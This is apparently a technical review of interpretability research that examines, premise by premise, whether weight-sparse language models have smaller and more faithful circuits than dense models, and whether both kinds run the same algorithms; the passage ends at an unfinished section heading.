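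We can't infer from these numbers how large the circuits in a weight-sparse model would be under the same test. If the quote circuit grew by the same factors, 11 to 25, its 12 nodes would become roughly 135 to 300. But the growth could be much smaller, because most nodes in a sparse model aren't connected to each other. Apart from the edges the quote circuit uses, its four main parts have only 32 edges to the rest of the network. Nodes elsewhere can disturb those parts only through these 32 edges, though they can also affect the final logits directly. Adversarial pruning of the released models would be a good way to measure the growth.

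### What remains without the premise

Even if none of the intact models used their pruned circuits, those circuits would still show that the tasks don't require large ones. But hand-written programs such as Lindner and colleagues' bracket checker can show that too. Weight-sparse training was supposed to add an example of a model that learned to predict code in general and still does the task with a small circuit. It provides that example only if the third premise holds, which is that the intact model uses its pruned circuit.

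The best evidence that the sparse model uses the small circuit comes from tests on the intact model. The intact model made both of the mistakes that the bracket circuit implies, on long nested lists and after a stray bracket. The same kind of test showed that many pruned circuits in Drori's two-name task were wrong. Those circuits implied that the model would fail on same-gender prompts, but the intact model usually got them right.

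In the quote circuit, the channel that carries the answer also tracks the quote type when the intact model reads ordinary code. Drori, by contrast, found nodes whose roles appeared only after pruning. The channel is an especially clean example, but it belongs to the circuit in question, so it is still good evidence that the intact model uses that circuit's method.

These tests are better evidence of how the intact model does the task than of how many parts it uses. The bracket test, for example, would give the same result whether the model used only the six main parts in the drawing or the full set of about 65, because the extra parts mostly repeat or amplify the same average. The model probably closes brackets by averaging, using dozens of parts rather than six.

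Gao and colleagues' own confidence varies in a similar way. They are "confident" about the quote mechanism and "reasonably confident" about the bracket one, but for the variable's type they say only what they believe the algorithm to be. For that circuit and the 17 they did not study by hand, the evidence for the premise comes mainly from the two ablation tests. Drori suggests building a measure of faithfulness into the pruning search and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

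## How much more spread out the dense model's circuits are

The fourth premise of the main argument is that dense models need larger circuits than equally capable weight-sparse models when researchers measure circuit size fairly. Gao and colleagues found a large difference, but they counted in units that suit the sparse model better.

### The 16-fold difference

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which is the average prediction error on general Python code. They pruned both models on each task to a range of target losses. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

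The ratio was about the same at every target, so it doesn't depend on the usual choice of 0.15. The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the per-task ratios, so it reflects a typical task rather than a few huge circuits. But the ratio could still vary a lot between tasks. If the dense circuits were 4 times larger on half of the tasks and 64 times larger on the other half, the result would still be 16.

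The ratio also depends on how well the search works in each model. A better search would raise it to 32 if it halved the size of only the sparse circuits, and lower it to 8 if it halved the size of only the dense ones.

### What equal loss leaves unequal

Matching the loss matters because longer training made the models better at predicting code and generally made their circuits bigger. Without matching, a dense model might have larger circuits only because it had learned more.

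The comparison doesn't match the models on width, total number of weights or activation sparsity. A model with 999 in 1,000 weights at zero predicts text worse than a dense model of the same size, so a dense model with equal loss will usually be smaller. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

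Width alone affects circuit size. When the researchers made their sparse models wider without adding nonzero weights, the predictions improved and the circuits shrank. A wider sparse model might therefore have produced a gap of more than 16, while a wide dense model whose training was stopped early, at the same loss, might have produced a smaller one.

None of this contradicts the fourth premise, which claims only that dense models of equal ability have larger circuits, whatever the cause. But sparse weights are only one of several differences between the two models that together produce the figure of 16.

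### The same comparison in English

The replication on simple English stories repeated the comparison using zero ablation and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. In the tasks of choosing "he" or "she" and of handling two names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. The result was weaker for choosing between a question mark and a full stop, where only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model and the reduction was smaller than in the other tasks.

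The question task differs from the others in two ways that could explain this. It uses real sentences from the training text, while the other tasks fill a template with one of ten names. Real sentences can signal a question in many ways, so even the best circuit may have to combine several cues. The task also includes only sentences for which the dense model gave the right mark a probability above 30%, and above 80% when the choice was between the two marks alone. This selection may have removed sentences that would have needed a bigger circuit in the dense model.

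If the use of real sentences is the reason, the 16-fold figure may overstate the gap on ordinary text, since Gao and colleagues wrote all of their tasks by hand. However, one task is not enough to tell whether real sentences are the reason.

The search could also favour the sparse models, because it can build working circuits from parts that the intact model uses for something else. A wider model has more such parts to choose from. Repeating the comparison with a stricter test of faithfulness would show how much this matters.

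### Edges that come with the nodes

Counting every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes can be unfair to a dense model. If a circuit in a dense model keeps *a* channels that an MLP block reads, *n* neurons, and *b* channels that the block writes to, it has n(a + b) edges.

Suppose a circuit keeps 20 neurons, 20 channels they can read from and 20 channels they can write to, for a total of 60 nodes. In a dense model, each neuron connects to all 40 channels, which gives 20 × 40 = 800 edges. In a sparse model, each neuron might read from only two channels and write to only two, which gives 80 edges, a tenth as many for the same number of nodes.

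The effect is smaller in tiny circuits. In a dense model, the quote circuit's 12 nodes in the same arrangement would have 15 edges instead of 9: four into the neurons, four out of them, six into the query, key and value, and one out of the value.

These extra weights shouldn't be ignored, since each could affect the answer. But a fairer count would remove edges from both models' circuits until the task loss reached the target. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and that they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

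The replication avoided this problem by counting nodes, and it still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of its three tasks. So the gap is unlikely to come entirely from the way edges accumulate between nodes. But node counts have a different weakness, because many of the nodes are residual channels.

### Every edge ends at a channel

Each weight in a transformer block either reads from the residual stream or writes to it, so every edge inside a block has a residual channel at one end. The edge count therefore depends on whether these channels are sensible units.

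Sparse training makes them sensible, but in a dense model, rotating the residual stream can turn one edge into thousands without changing the outputs.

Attention heads have the same problem on a smaller scale. A head uses its queries and keys only through their dot product, and rotating both by the same matrix R changes nothing:

(Rq)·(Rk) = q·k.

Values can also be rotated if the output matrix rotates them back. A head with 16 channels that needs just one query, one key and one value channel could therefore appear to need 16 of each. This applies to a plain attention head, but functions that act on each channel separately, such as AbsTopK, would rule out these rotations.

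Pruning may remove part of this inflation. Suppose one neuron writes a signal to the stream and another reads it, and the signal is spread evenly over 2,048 channels. Keeping every channel takes 2,048 edges for writing and 2,048 for reading, compared with two edges in total in the best basis. If the search keeps only 128 channels, they carry one sixteenth of the signal. As long as nothing else in those channels varies within the task, a later rescaling step can restore the signal's strength, and the circuit needs only 256 edges, 128 for writing and 128 for reading.

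How many channels the search has to keep depends on how much unrelated information they carry. A poor choice of units could therefore make a dense circuit look anywhere from slightly to hundreds of times too large, so the size of this effect has to be measured.

### Counting neurons in dense models

MLP neurons offer a way around the problem because they form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues got the 100-fold reduction in Llama 3.1 8B by counting neurons instead of the MLP's output channels, and they found a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B, a model from a different family.

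To see why neurons do better, they also scored each unit's importance to the answer. The neurons' scores varied more, with more units at the extremes, so a circuit could capture most of the total effect with fewer units.

With the same scoring method, their circuits of about 200 neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Learned units therefore do not always give smaller circuits than the model's own neurons.

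A factor of 100 is larger than a factor of 16, so it is tempting to conclude that better units would eliminate the gap. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Gao and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small models of Python code | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Nodes | Neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of residual channels | MLP neurons |
| One neuron at two token positions | One node | Two nodes |
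| Edges | Nonzero weights | Estimated effects of one neuron on another |
| Search | Learned on-off switches | Ranking by a gradient-based score |
| Target | A fixed task loss | A share of the intact model's logit difference |

Counting positions separately noticeably raises the number of nodes. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 is among the most important at three positions, so it counts as three nodes. The search method probably affects the count even more, since Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned switches than by ranking nodes. A better search might therefore find a circuit with fewer than 200 neurons in Llama.

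The edge counts are even harder to compare. Arora and colleagues got about 100,000 edges by starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimating how strongly each one affects the others. Each edge combines everything that passes from one neuron to another through the whole residual stream. In Gao and colleagues' terms, it would be a set of paths, each with one weight for writing and one for reading.

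The factor of 100 compares neurons with output channels in the same model. Gao and colleagues' circuits already include neurons as nodes, so counting only neurons would exclude just some of their nodes. A useful comparison would count only neurons in the circuits of a dense model and a sparse one, on the same task and at the same loss.

### Behaviours that need only a few neurons

Subject-verb agreement is a single task that researchers chose in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for any small groups of neurons that the model uses repeatedly. For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer that seemed to matter most for the next token. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than expected by chance, then split the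 resulting network into groups of at most 128 neurons.

They tested the groups on ten million new prompts. To pass, a group had to meet three conditions in some set of layers:

- Removing the group changed the model's prediction substantially.
- Keeping the group while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers changed the prediction very little.
- Removing the group and the other neurons together changed the prediction substantially, which showed that those layers mattered.

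The tests never removed a set of 17 neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts. When the researchers required the same group to work across at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, the method covered about 10% of prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. Some of the successes may therefore be accidental, but probably not most of them.

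One group makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers, which contain 86,016 MLP neurons. The researchers measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four of the 17 protected neurons, gave 0.053.

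This small group still contains more neurons than the task needs. On a sample of 100 prompts, two of the six neurons did almost as well as all six, with an average divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.06. Removing any one of the six also made almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The redundancy suggests that some of the spreading in dense models is real, since a poor choice of residual channels can't explain why six neurons share work that two could do.

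Another group, with 32 neurons in eight layers, closes parentheses. After `class Solution(object`, the model gave `):` a probability of 96%. Without the group, it gave `:` a probability of 92%, leaving the parenthesis open. This task is similar to those Gao and colleagues studied, but 32 is not the size of the full circuit, because the tests changed only MLP neurons at the last token in those eight layers and left the attention heads and the other 24 layers intact.

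The search found no small group of neurons for about 90% of prompts. The computations behind those predictions may be spread over many neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups. For example, it can't find mechanisms that use neurons at several token positions, and it needs enough prompts that show the same behaviour. The results show that dense models do some things with few neurons, but not how common this is.

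### Learned units

Neurons are the best units that a dense model provides ready-made, but researchers can also look for better ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition does this by splitting a weight matrix into simple parts. If W reads the residual stream h, Bushnaq and colleagues approximate its effect as

Wh ≈ Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ·h).

Each component reads the stream along one direction, vᵢ, and writes along another, uᵢ. Rotating the stream turns vᵢ into Qvᵢ, but it is still one component, so the count doesn't depend on how it lines up with the channels. A matrix can also have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate overlapping features, which no rotation can do.

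Even in these units, a dense model may need large circuits, like the 150-component circuit for predicting "her" in the previous section. But without the same adversarial test on a weight-sparse model, we can't tell how much larger the dense circuit is than the sparse one.

Gao and colleagues object that circuits in learned units may partly reflect the chosen abstractions instead of the model's own mechanisms. The count also leaves out the complexity of the units themselves. Specifying a direction in a stream with 2,048 channels takes 2,048 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 8 bits each. Identifying which of 118 million weights is an edge takes about 27 bits, so the quote circuit's nine edges take about 243 bits, plus the values of the weights. A circuit with one learned component could therefore take more information to describe than the whole quote circuit.

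One can reply that researchers learn these directions once and use them for every task. If 1,000 tasks share one set of directions, a fair comparison would count that set once across all the tasks, rather than in full for each one.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a layer of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. To keep the units simple, the method limits each one to reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs.

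This method can greatly reduce the number of edges in a dense matrix. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 1 has 10,000 edges. A single new unit can replace them by adding up the 100 inputs and sending the sum to the 100 outputs, which takes 200 edges. Real matrices are less regular, so the method only approximates them. The researchers choose the factors that make the approximation most accurate on activations the model actually produces.

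They tested models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-27B on tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name or pronoun. When their replacement matched another method's loss before pruning, it typically reached the same sufficiency or necessity target with fewer active edges. As a control, they used ordinary factorizations that reproduce the matrix exactly but connect each unit to almost every input and output. These didn't give the same advantage, so the advantage seems to require sparse connections.

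One of the alternatives was a model trained from scratch with sparse weights, so this work comes close to the comparison required for the fourth premise. If the factored model matched the sparse-trained one across many tasks, this would suggest that the original dense model was already close to one with compact circuits. But the researchers made the comparison after replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, and they had to retrain the nonzero values because small errors accumulated. The compact circuits are therefore in the retrained replacement, which may not compute its answers exactly as the original did.

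### A comparison without chosen tasks

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights doesn't require anyone to choose a task. It checks whether a short rule can predict where a weight matters. They ran it on two sparse models and two dense ones. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
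|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and come from the replication. The other two models differ from each other in size, design and training text. The sparse story model's advantage over the dense one is 1.6-fold on the text used to write the rules and 6.4-fold under the strictest test. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used different language models to write the rules, the percentages changed by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

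The advantage grows under the strictest test partly because single weights in dense models tend to have tiny effects. If removing a weight barely changes the loss, the weight's score depends heavily on which text the researchers use. For Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 85 to 90% for the sparse models. A dense weight may therefore fail the test because its effect is too small to measure reliably, even if it has a clear role.

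The percentages also don't show how many nonzero weights each model has. About 98% of the weights in the sparse model of stories are zero, so about 20 of every 1,000 are nonzero, and about 2 of those have a reliable description. In the dense model, all 1,000 are nonzero and about 15 have a reliable description. The dense model therefore has more weights with a reliable description, but it also has about 985 without one, compared with about 18 in the sparse model.

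This test avoids hand-picked tasks, but its results still depend on the choice of units. Each weight in an MLP block connects a neuron to a residual channel, so a dense model's weights may be hard to describe only because its channels are poor units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply the same test to dense models once researchers find better units for them.

Most of the sparse models' weights also remain unexplained. One neuron in the sparse model of stories responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and it has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 weights with the largest effects. Some increase the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, while others reduce it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". The remaining 66 had effects too small to measure, and some of the 20 failed the test.

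Other weights may fail because the rules are too simple. They are short pieces of code that look at nearby tokens, so they can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string". The weights could also have several unrelated roles, in which case the sparse models still contain some of the tangle that sparse training was supposed to remove. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes.

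### How much of the gap could come from units

If better units made the dense circuits 4 times smaller and left the sparse ones unchanged, a fourfold gap would remain. A 16-fold reduction would close the gap, and the fourth premise would then be false for these models.

The choice of units might account for the whole gap, since a rotation can inflate a circuit by far more than 16-fold, and changing units made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama. It probably doesn't, because the redundant neurons in Llama show that a dense model can spread work over more neurons than it needs. But that evidence comes from one behaviour in a much larger model, and it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect in the models that Gao and colleagues compared.

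A simple first step would be to count only the MLP neurons in each model's circuits. Neurons are meaningful units in both kinds of model, so a large remaining gap would be good evidence that the dense model spreads its computation more widely. This count would miss any spreading within attention heads.

Researchers could also measure the effect of units directly. They could take a sparse model trained without AbsTopK, randomly rotate its residual stream, adjust the weights to keep its outputs the same, and prune it with the usual method. Since the computation would be unchanged, any growth in its circuits would come from the units alone. If the circuits grew 16-fold or more, the original gap would be weak evidence of a difference in computation. Twofold growth would suggest that units explain only a small part of the gap. This experiment would probably overestimate the effect, because a trained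 dense model may be better aligned with its channels than a randomly rotated one.

To settle the question, researchers would need to search for the best units in both models and prune the circuits again in those units. The models would need equal loss and, as far as possible, equal width and activation sparsity. The comparison should also count edges that matter individually, include the description length of any learned units, and use a faithfulness test strict enough to reject accidental circuits.

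## Whether dense models run the same algorithm

The fifth premise of the main argument is that dense models do these tasks with the same algorithms as weight-sparse models. If dense models use different algorithms, their circuits might be larger because they handle more cases, and might have no compact version.

Two models run the same algorithm, in the sense that matters here, if they compute the same intermediate quantities in the same order and use them in the same way. It doesn't matter how many channels hold each quantity. The sparse model's bracket circuit computes the share of tokens that are opening brackets, then compares it with a threshold. A dense model of similar ability could close lists in one of three ways:

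- It computes the same share and applies the same threshold, but each step involves hundreds of nodes.
- It computes something else, such as which brackets are still open.
- It adds up the outputs of several partial mechanisms, and the share of opening brackets is at most one of them.

The premise holds only if the first of these is true. A model with several partial mechanisms might contain the compact algorithm, but some of the model's extra nodes would belong to the other mechanisms.

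### Failing on the same lists

The bracket circuit's signal gets weaker as a nested list gets longer, so the sparse model eventually predicts `]` instead of `]]`. Gao and colleagues tested dense models of similar ability and found that they make the same mistake. This is some evidence that dense models run the same algorithm, because the researchers based the test on the sparse circuit, without having analysed the dense models.

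But other algorithms would fail on long lists too. Suppose an attention head gives a bracket that is still open a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. With 10 tokens, the softmax gives the bracket a weight of 0.86. With 200 tokens, the weight is only 0.22, because the other tokens' shares add up. The head's signal fades with length even though it doesn't average brackets. Long nested lists may also be rare in the training text, which could cause the same failure.

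Even two kinds of averaging can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one model averages opening brackets only, and another also counts each closing bracket as −1. Both predict `]]` if the average is above 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Closing brackets | Tokens | Opening only | Opening minus closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.20, `]]` (right) | 0.20, `]]` (right) |
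| Long nested list | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.10, `]` (wrong) | 0.10, `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after two finished lists | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0.20, `]]` (wrong) | 0.07, `]` (right) |

The two models give different answers after the finished lists but the same answer on the long list. The stray bracket in a comment, which fooled the sparse model, would not distinguish them either, because it is never closed and so raises both averages. A shared error is evidence of a shared algorithm only to the extent that other plausible algorithms would have avoided it.

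### Finding the same tokens hard

Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting weights. They offer this as some evidence that the two kinds of model have analogous circuits.

The correlation between two models' per-token losses is weak evidence that they run the same algorithm, because most of it probably comes from the text. Any model will find the first use of a new variable name hard to predict and the colon after `else` easy. Suppose a token's loss is the sum of a text-dependent part with a variance of 4 and a model-dependent part with a variance of 0.25. Even if the model-dependent parts are unrelated, the two models' losses will have a correlation of 4/4.25, or 0.94. Few tokens close a quote or a bracket, so a model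 could also close brackets in an entirely different way without much effect on the correlation.

Earlier work on brackets suggests that two dense models don't always learn the same algorithm, which would make the comparison with different seeds less useful.

### Many ways to match brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings with several types of bracket, such as `[()]`. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model has to know which opening bracket is the last one still open. The obvious method is to have an attention head attend to that bracket. The trained two-layer models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed from one another and mostly did not match this method.

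The researchers proved that the task leaves room for this variety. They considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Under some minor conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if

(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ M (e(x) − e(y)) = 0.

Here e(o) and e(c) are the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket o and its matching closing bracket c, and x and y are any two closing brackets that could be the current token. M is the product of the second layer's key and query matrices, so e(o)ᵀMe(x) is the attention score of o when the current token is x. The equation therefore means that the difference between the scores of o and c is the same for every current token. This fixes the ratio of their attention weights, so the two brackets can have values that always cancel.

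Attending equally to every token satisfies the equation because all the scores are the same. Suppose that in the string `([]`, `(` contributes the vector a, `[` contributes b, and `]` contributes −b. The sum is a, which signals to the next part of the model that the round bracket is still open. A head that attends only to `(` also gets a. Adding up the whole string and looking up a single token therefore both give the right answer.

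Models with different attention patterns can still run the same algorithm. All the optimal models can be described as making finished pairs cancel, and at that level they do the same thing. But the result shows that training can reach many different solutions even on a task this simple, so a sparse model and a dense one could easily end up with different ones. Wen and colleagues also found that models in which finished pairs came closer to cancelling generalised better, and that penalising imbalance during training improved predictions on longer strings.

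### Translating between a dense and a sparse model

More direct evidence comes from bridges, which are learned maps between the residual streams of two models. Gao and colleagues trained a new weight-sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model, placing one bridge before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, f, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, g, which does the reverse. The encoder is a linear map followed by AbsTopK, which keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is just a linear map.

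The training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text. If hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ are the dense and sparse residual streams before block i, the translation loss is

Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)],

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. The other two losses come from hybrid runs. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to block i, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model finishes the job. In the other kind, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses measure how far the hybrid's predictions are from the dense model's own, using KL divergence.

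The hybrid runs matter because a translation can be accurate overall and still lose information the model needs. If the quote type accounts for 1% of the squared length of the stream, a bridge that drops it has an error of only about 0.01. But the model that finishes the run would then lack the information needed to predict the right quote, which would raise the hybrid loss.

Ideally, the researchers would have trained on every mixture of dense and sparse blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks, which gives 256 mixtures, so they used only the runs that switch between the dense and sparse models once.

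### Steering the dense model

The bridges let researchers edit one channel in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues picked a channel from a pruned circuit and measured how its activation differed between two prompts. They multiplied this difference by the bridge's weights for that channel, scaled the result by a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full difference), and added it to the dense model's activations.

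For example, suppose the quote-type channel is 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote, so switching from double to single changes it by −2. If the bridge connects this channel to three dense channels with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the full edit adds −1, 0.4 and −0.2 to them. An edit with strength 0.5 adds half as much.

In the first experiment, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit changed the quote type just before the last attention block. The four-layer dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second experiment used another sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, and the task was to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One of the sparse model's channels was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`. Making this channel behave as if the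 line began with `while` raised the dense model's probability of a colon after `return True`, but less steeply than in the quote experiment.

These edits are better evidence than shared errors because they change the dense model's internal quantities. The quote experiment shows that the dense model stores the quote type in a direction that the bridge can find, and that later parts of the model use it. But almost any method of closing a string has to store the quote type somewhere, and the edit doesn't show how the dense model computed it or how many heads read it.

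The effect on colons was weaker, perhaps because the bridge captures only part of the dense model's representation, which fits the researchers' description of the result as a partial edit. Alternatively, the dense model may have other ways, unaffected by the edit, of detecting that the line began with `return`.

### Why the matched model is weaker evidence

Training rewarded the bridged sparse model for having activations that translate into the dense model's before every block, so some agreement between the two models is a result of that training. If a sparse model trained independently of the dense model still computed the same intermediate quantities, that would be good evidence that both kinds of training lead to the same algorithm.

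Gao and colleagues report that the bridged model's quote circuit looks similar to the 12-node circuit from a sparse model trained without bridges. So the 12-node circuit is indirectly linked to the dense model, and its compact algorithm is compatible with the dense model's activations, at least for quotes. But the resemblance is not very surprising, because a sparse model has few simple ways to close a quote.

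Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a dense model and a sparse model separately, freezing both, and then training the bridges. Since neither model could adapt to the other, hybrid runs that performed well would show that the two had independently arrived at similar intermediate quantities. The bridges would have to stay simple, because a powerful enough bridge could do part of the task itself.

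The bridged model is more useful for testing whether one particular dense model's algorithm has a compact form. If the hybrids worked well for every mixture of dense and sparse blocks, the sparse model would be a block-by-block translation of the dense one, and its compact circuits would translate the dense model's circuits. Each dense block could still carry out its step differently from the corresponding sparse block. Gao and colleagues call their bridge results preliminary, and the steering experiments cover two channels and one small dense model.

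### Heads and neurons that disagree

Some dense models seem to combine many mechanisms of uneven quality. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs `)))`. The correct answer was one to four closing parentheses, always as a single token. All the models were always right on one or two. Most did badly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

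The researchers multiplied the output of each attention head and neuron by the model's output matrix to see which of the four answers each one favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one answer, six for two, and one for all four. This last head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Of the 131,072 neurons, 852 were accurate for one answer and six for two.

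A neuron is limited because it always writes along the same direction and can change only the sign and size of its output. One CodeLlama neuron helps with both `)` and `))))` because its activation is negative when the answer is `)` and positive when it is `))))`. But the positive activation also promotes the wrong answer `)))` along with the right one.

The model's answer depends on the sum of its heads' contributions. If one good head adds 2 to the logit of `))))` relative to `)))`, and four unreliable heads each subtract 0.6, the total is −0.4 and the model gets the answer wrong. Multiplying the good head's output by 1.5 raises the total to 0.6, which corrects the answer. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on four parentheses from 0% to around 100%. In Pythia-6.9b, boosting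 either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads had the same effect.

This may be weaker evidence for several partial mechanisms working side by side than it looks, because a part can count as accurate without computing anything about the prompt. A head that always favours `)` counts as accurate for that answer because it is right on every prompt where the answer is `)`. Many of the parts that are accurate for a single answer may likewise favour that answer on every prompt.

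The method also examines only the parts that write directly to the output. Several heads could read the same count of open parentheses from an earlier layer, in which case the model would have one algorithm with many outputs. The two interchangeable sets of heads in Pythia fit this possibility. The weight-sparse bracket circuit had some duplication too, since layer 3 mostly repeated the work of layer 2.

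CodeLlama's best head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The sparse bracket circuit instead averages over the whole text, which suggests that the two use different algorithms. However, the prompts contain no closed parentheses, so they don't test whether the head would skip a completed function call. The researchers add that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit of boosting, and that their method assumes the parts' contributions simply add together.

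### Two circuits for one task

A dense model with several complete circuits for a task may not have a single algorithm to compare with the sparse model's. Chen and colleagues found two large circuits in GPT-2 for choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John. The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total.

The search penalised overlap, so the low figure shows how different two working circuits can be, not how different the circuits from two ordinary searches would be. The overlap is still higher than chance, since GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, and two random sets as large as these circuits would share about 46. Searches without the penalty also found different circuits. Across 20 such runs, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges were in all of them.

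The deletion test suggests that the two circuits are less independent than the 4.1% implies. When the researchers removed only the smaller circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the larger circuit could do the task by itself in the intact model, GPT-2 should have stayed accurate. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the larger circuit works only when everything outside it is removed.

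The researchers also found a three-edge circuit, which suggests that the larger circuits share a small but important part. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one head in layer 10 to the output, and it gets 86.7% of sentences right on its own. Removing any one of its edges from GPT-2 leaves accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. Deleting all three from the larger circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52%. An overlap score that weights all edges equally would not reflect how important these three are.

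GPT-2 may also use partly separate mechanisms for sentences that mention Mary before John and sentences that mention John first. With all three edges forbidden, the search could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could find a separate one for each order.

Chen and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to the way edges' contributions add up. Thirty edges have more than a billion possible subsets, and many have nearly the same total contribution. The task only requires the total to favour Mary over John, so many subsets pass. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, several accurate circuits with little overlap must exist.

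This explanation makes the multiple circuits less of a problem for the premise. If many subsets of one sum give the right answer, each subset may capture part of the same computation. A stricter requirement should then make the circuits more similar, and it did in runs with a search method called Edge Pruning. When the researchers required only the right name, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When they required a match to GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%, and the circuits grew from 320 edges to 499 on average. Much of the apparent variety therefore comes from how little the usual test requires, though circuits that overlap by only a third still differ substantially.

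### Comparing dense and sparse circuits part by part

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* directly compares the circuits of dense and sparse models. Its models predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The main comparison is between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The study took the ten highest-scoring items from each model's circuit and measured overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share three items, the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18.

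The answer depended on what the items were:

| What the study compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Groups of connections, random choice | 0.155 |
| Attention heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 |

The high figure for attention heads comes from how the program broke ties. If 50 heads in each model have the same score and the program picks the ten with the lowest index numbers, both lists will contain the same ten heads, even if the models have nothing in common.

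The low overlap doesn't show that the algorithms differ, though. Renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change what a model computes. If one model does a lookup with head 5 and the other does the same lookup with head 90, the overlap is zero even though the algorithm is the same.

Groups of connections are fairer to compare because they don't depend on head numbers. The study grouped connections by their layer, the types of parts they join, and whether those parts also belong to the circuits for simpler proofs. By this measure, the dense and sparse models overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Pairs of dense models with different seeds overlapped more, at 0.363. The dense and sparse models may therefore differ more than two dense models do, which counts against the premise.

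This evidence is also limited because two models could run the same algorithm in different layers, which would lower the score. The overlap with a 50% sparse model was 0.326, close to the figure for two dense models. Each dense–sparse figure comes from a single pair of models. The sparse models also keep far more of their weights than Gao and colleagues' models do. Pruned circuits from a larger set of these models, dense ones included, averaged about 42,000 nodes, so they provide little evidence about circuits with a dozen nodes.

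At a coarser level, the two models looked alike. In one example proof, both used attention to select information from earlier in the text and copy it to a later position, where MLP blocks raised the logits for the right proof step. But most transformer algorithms that look something up would fit this description. A useful description is detailed enough that the candidate algorithms make different predictions, but not so detailed that no two models match.

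### A test that could settle it

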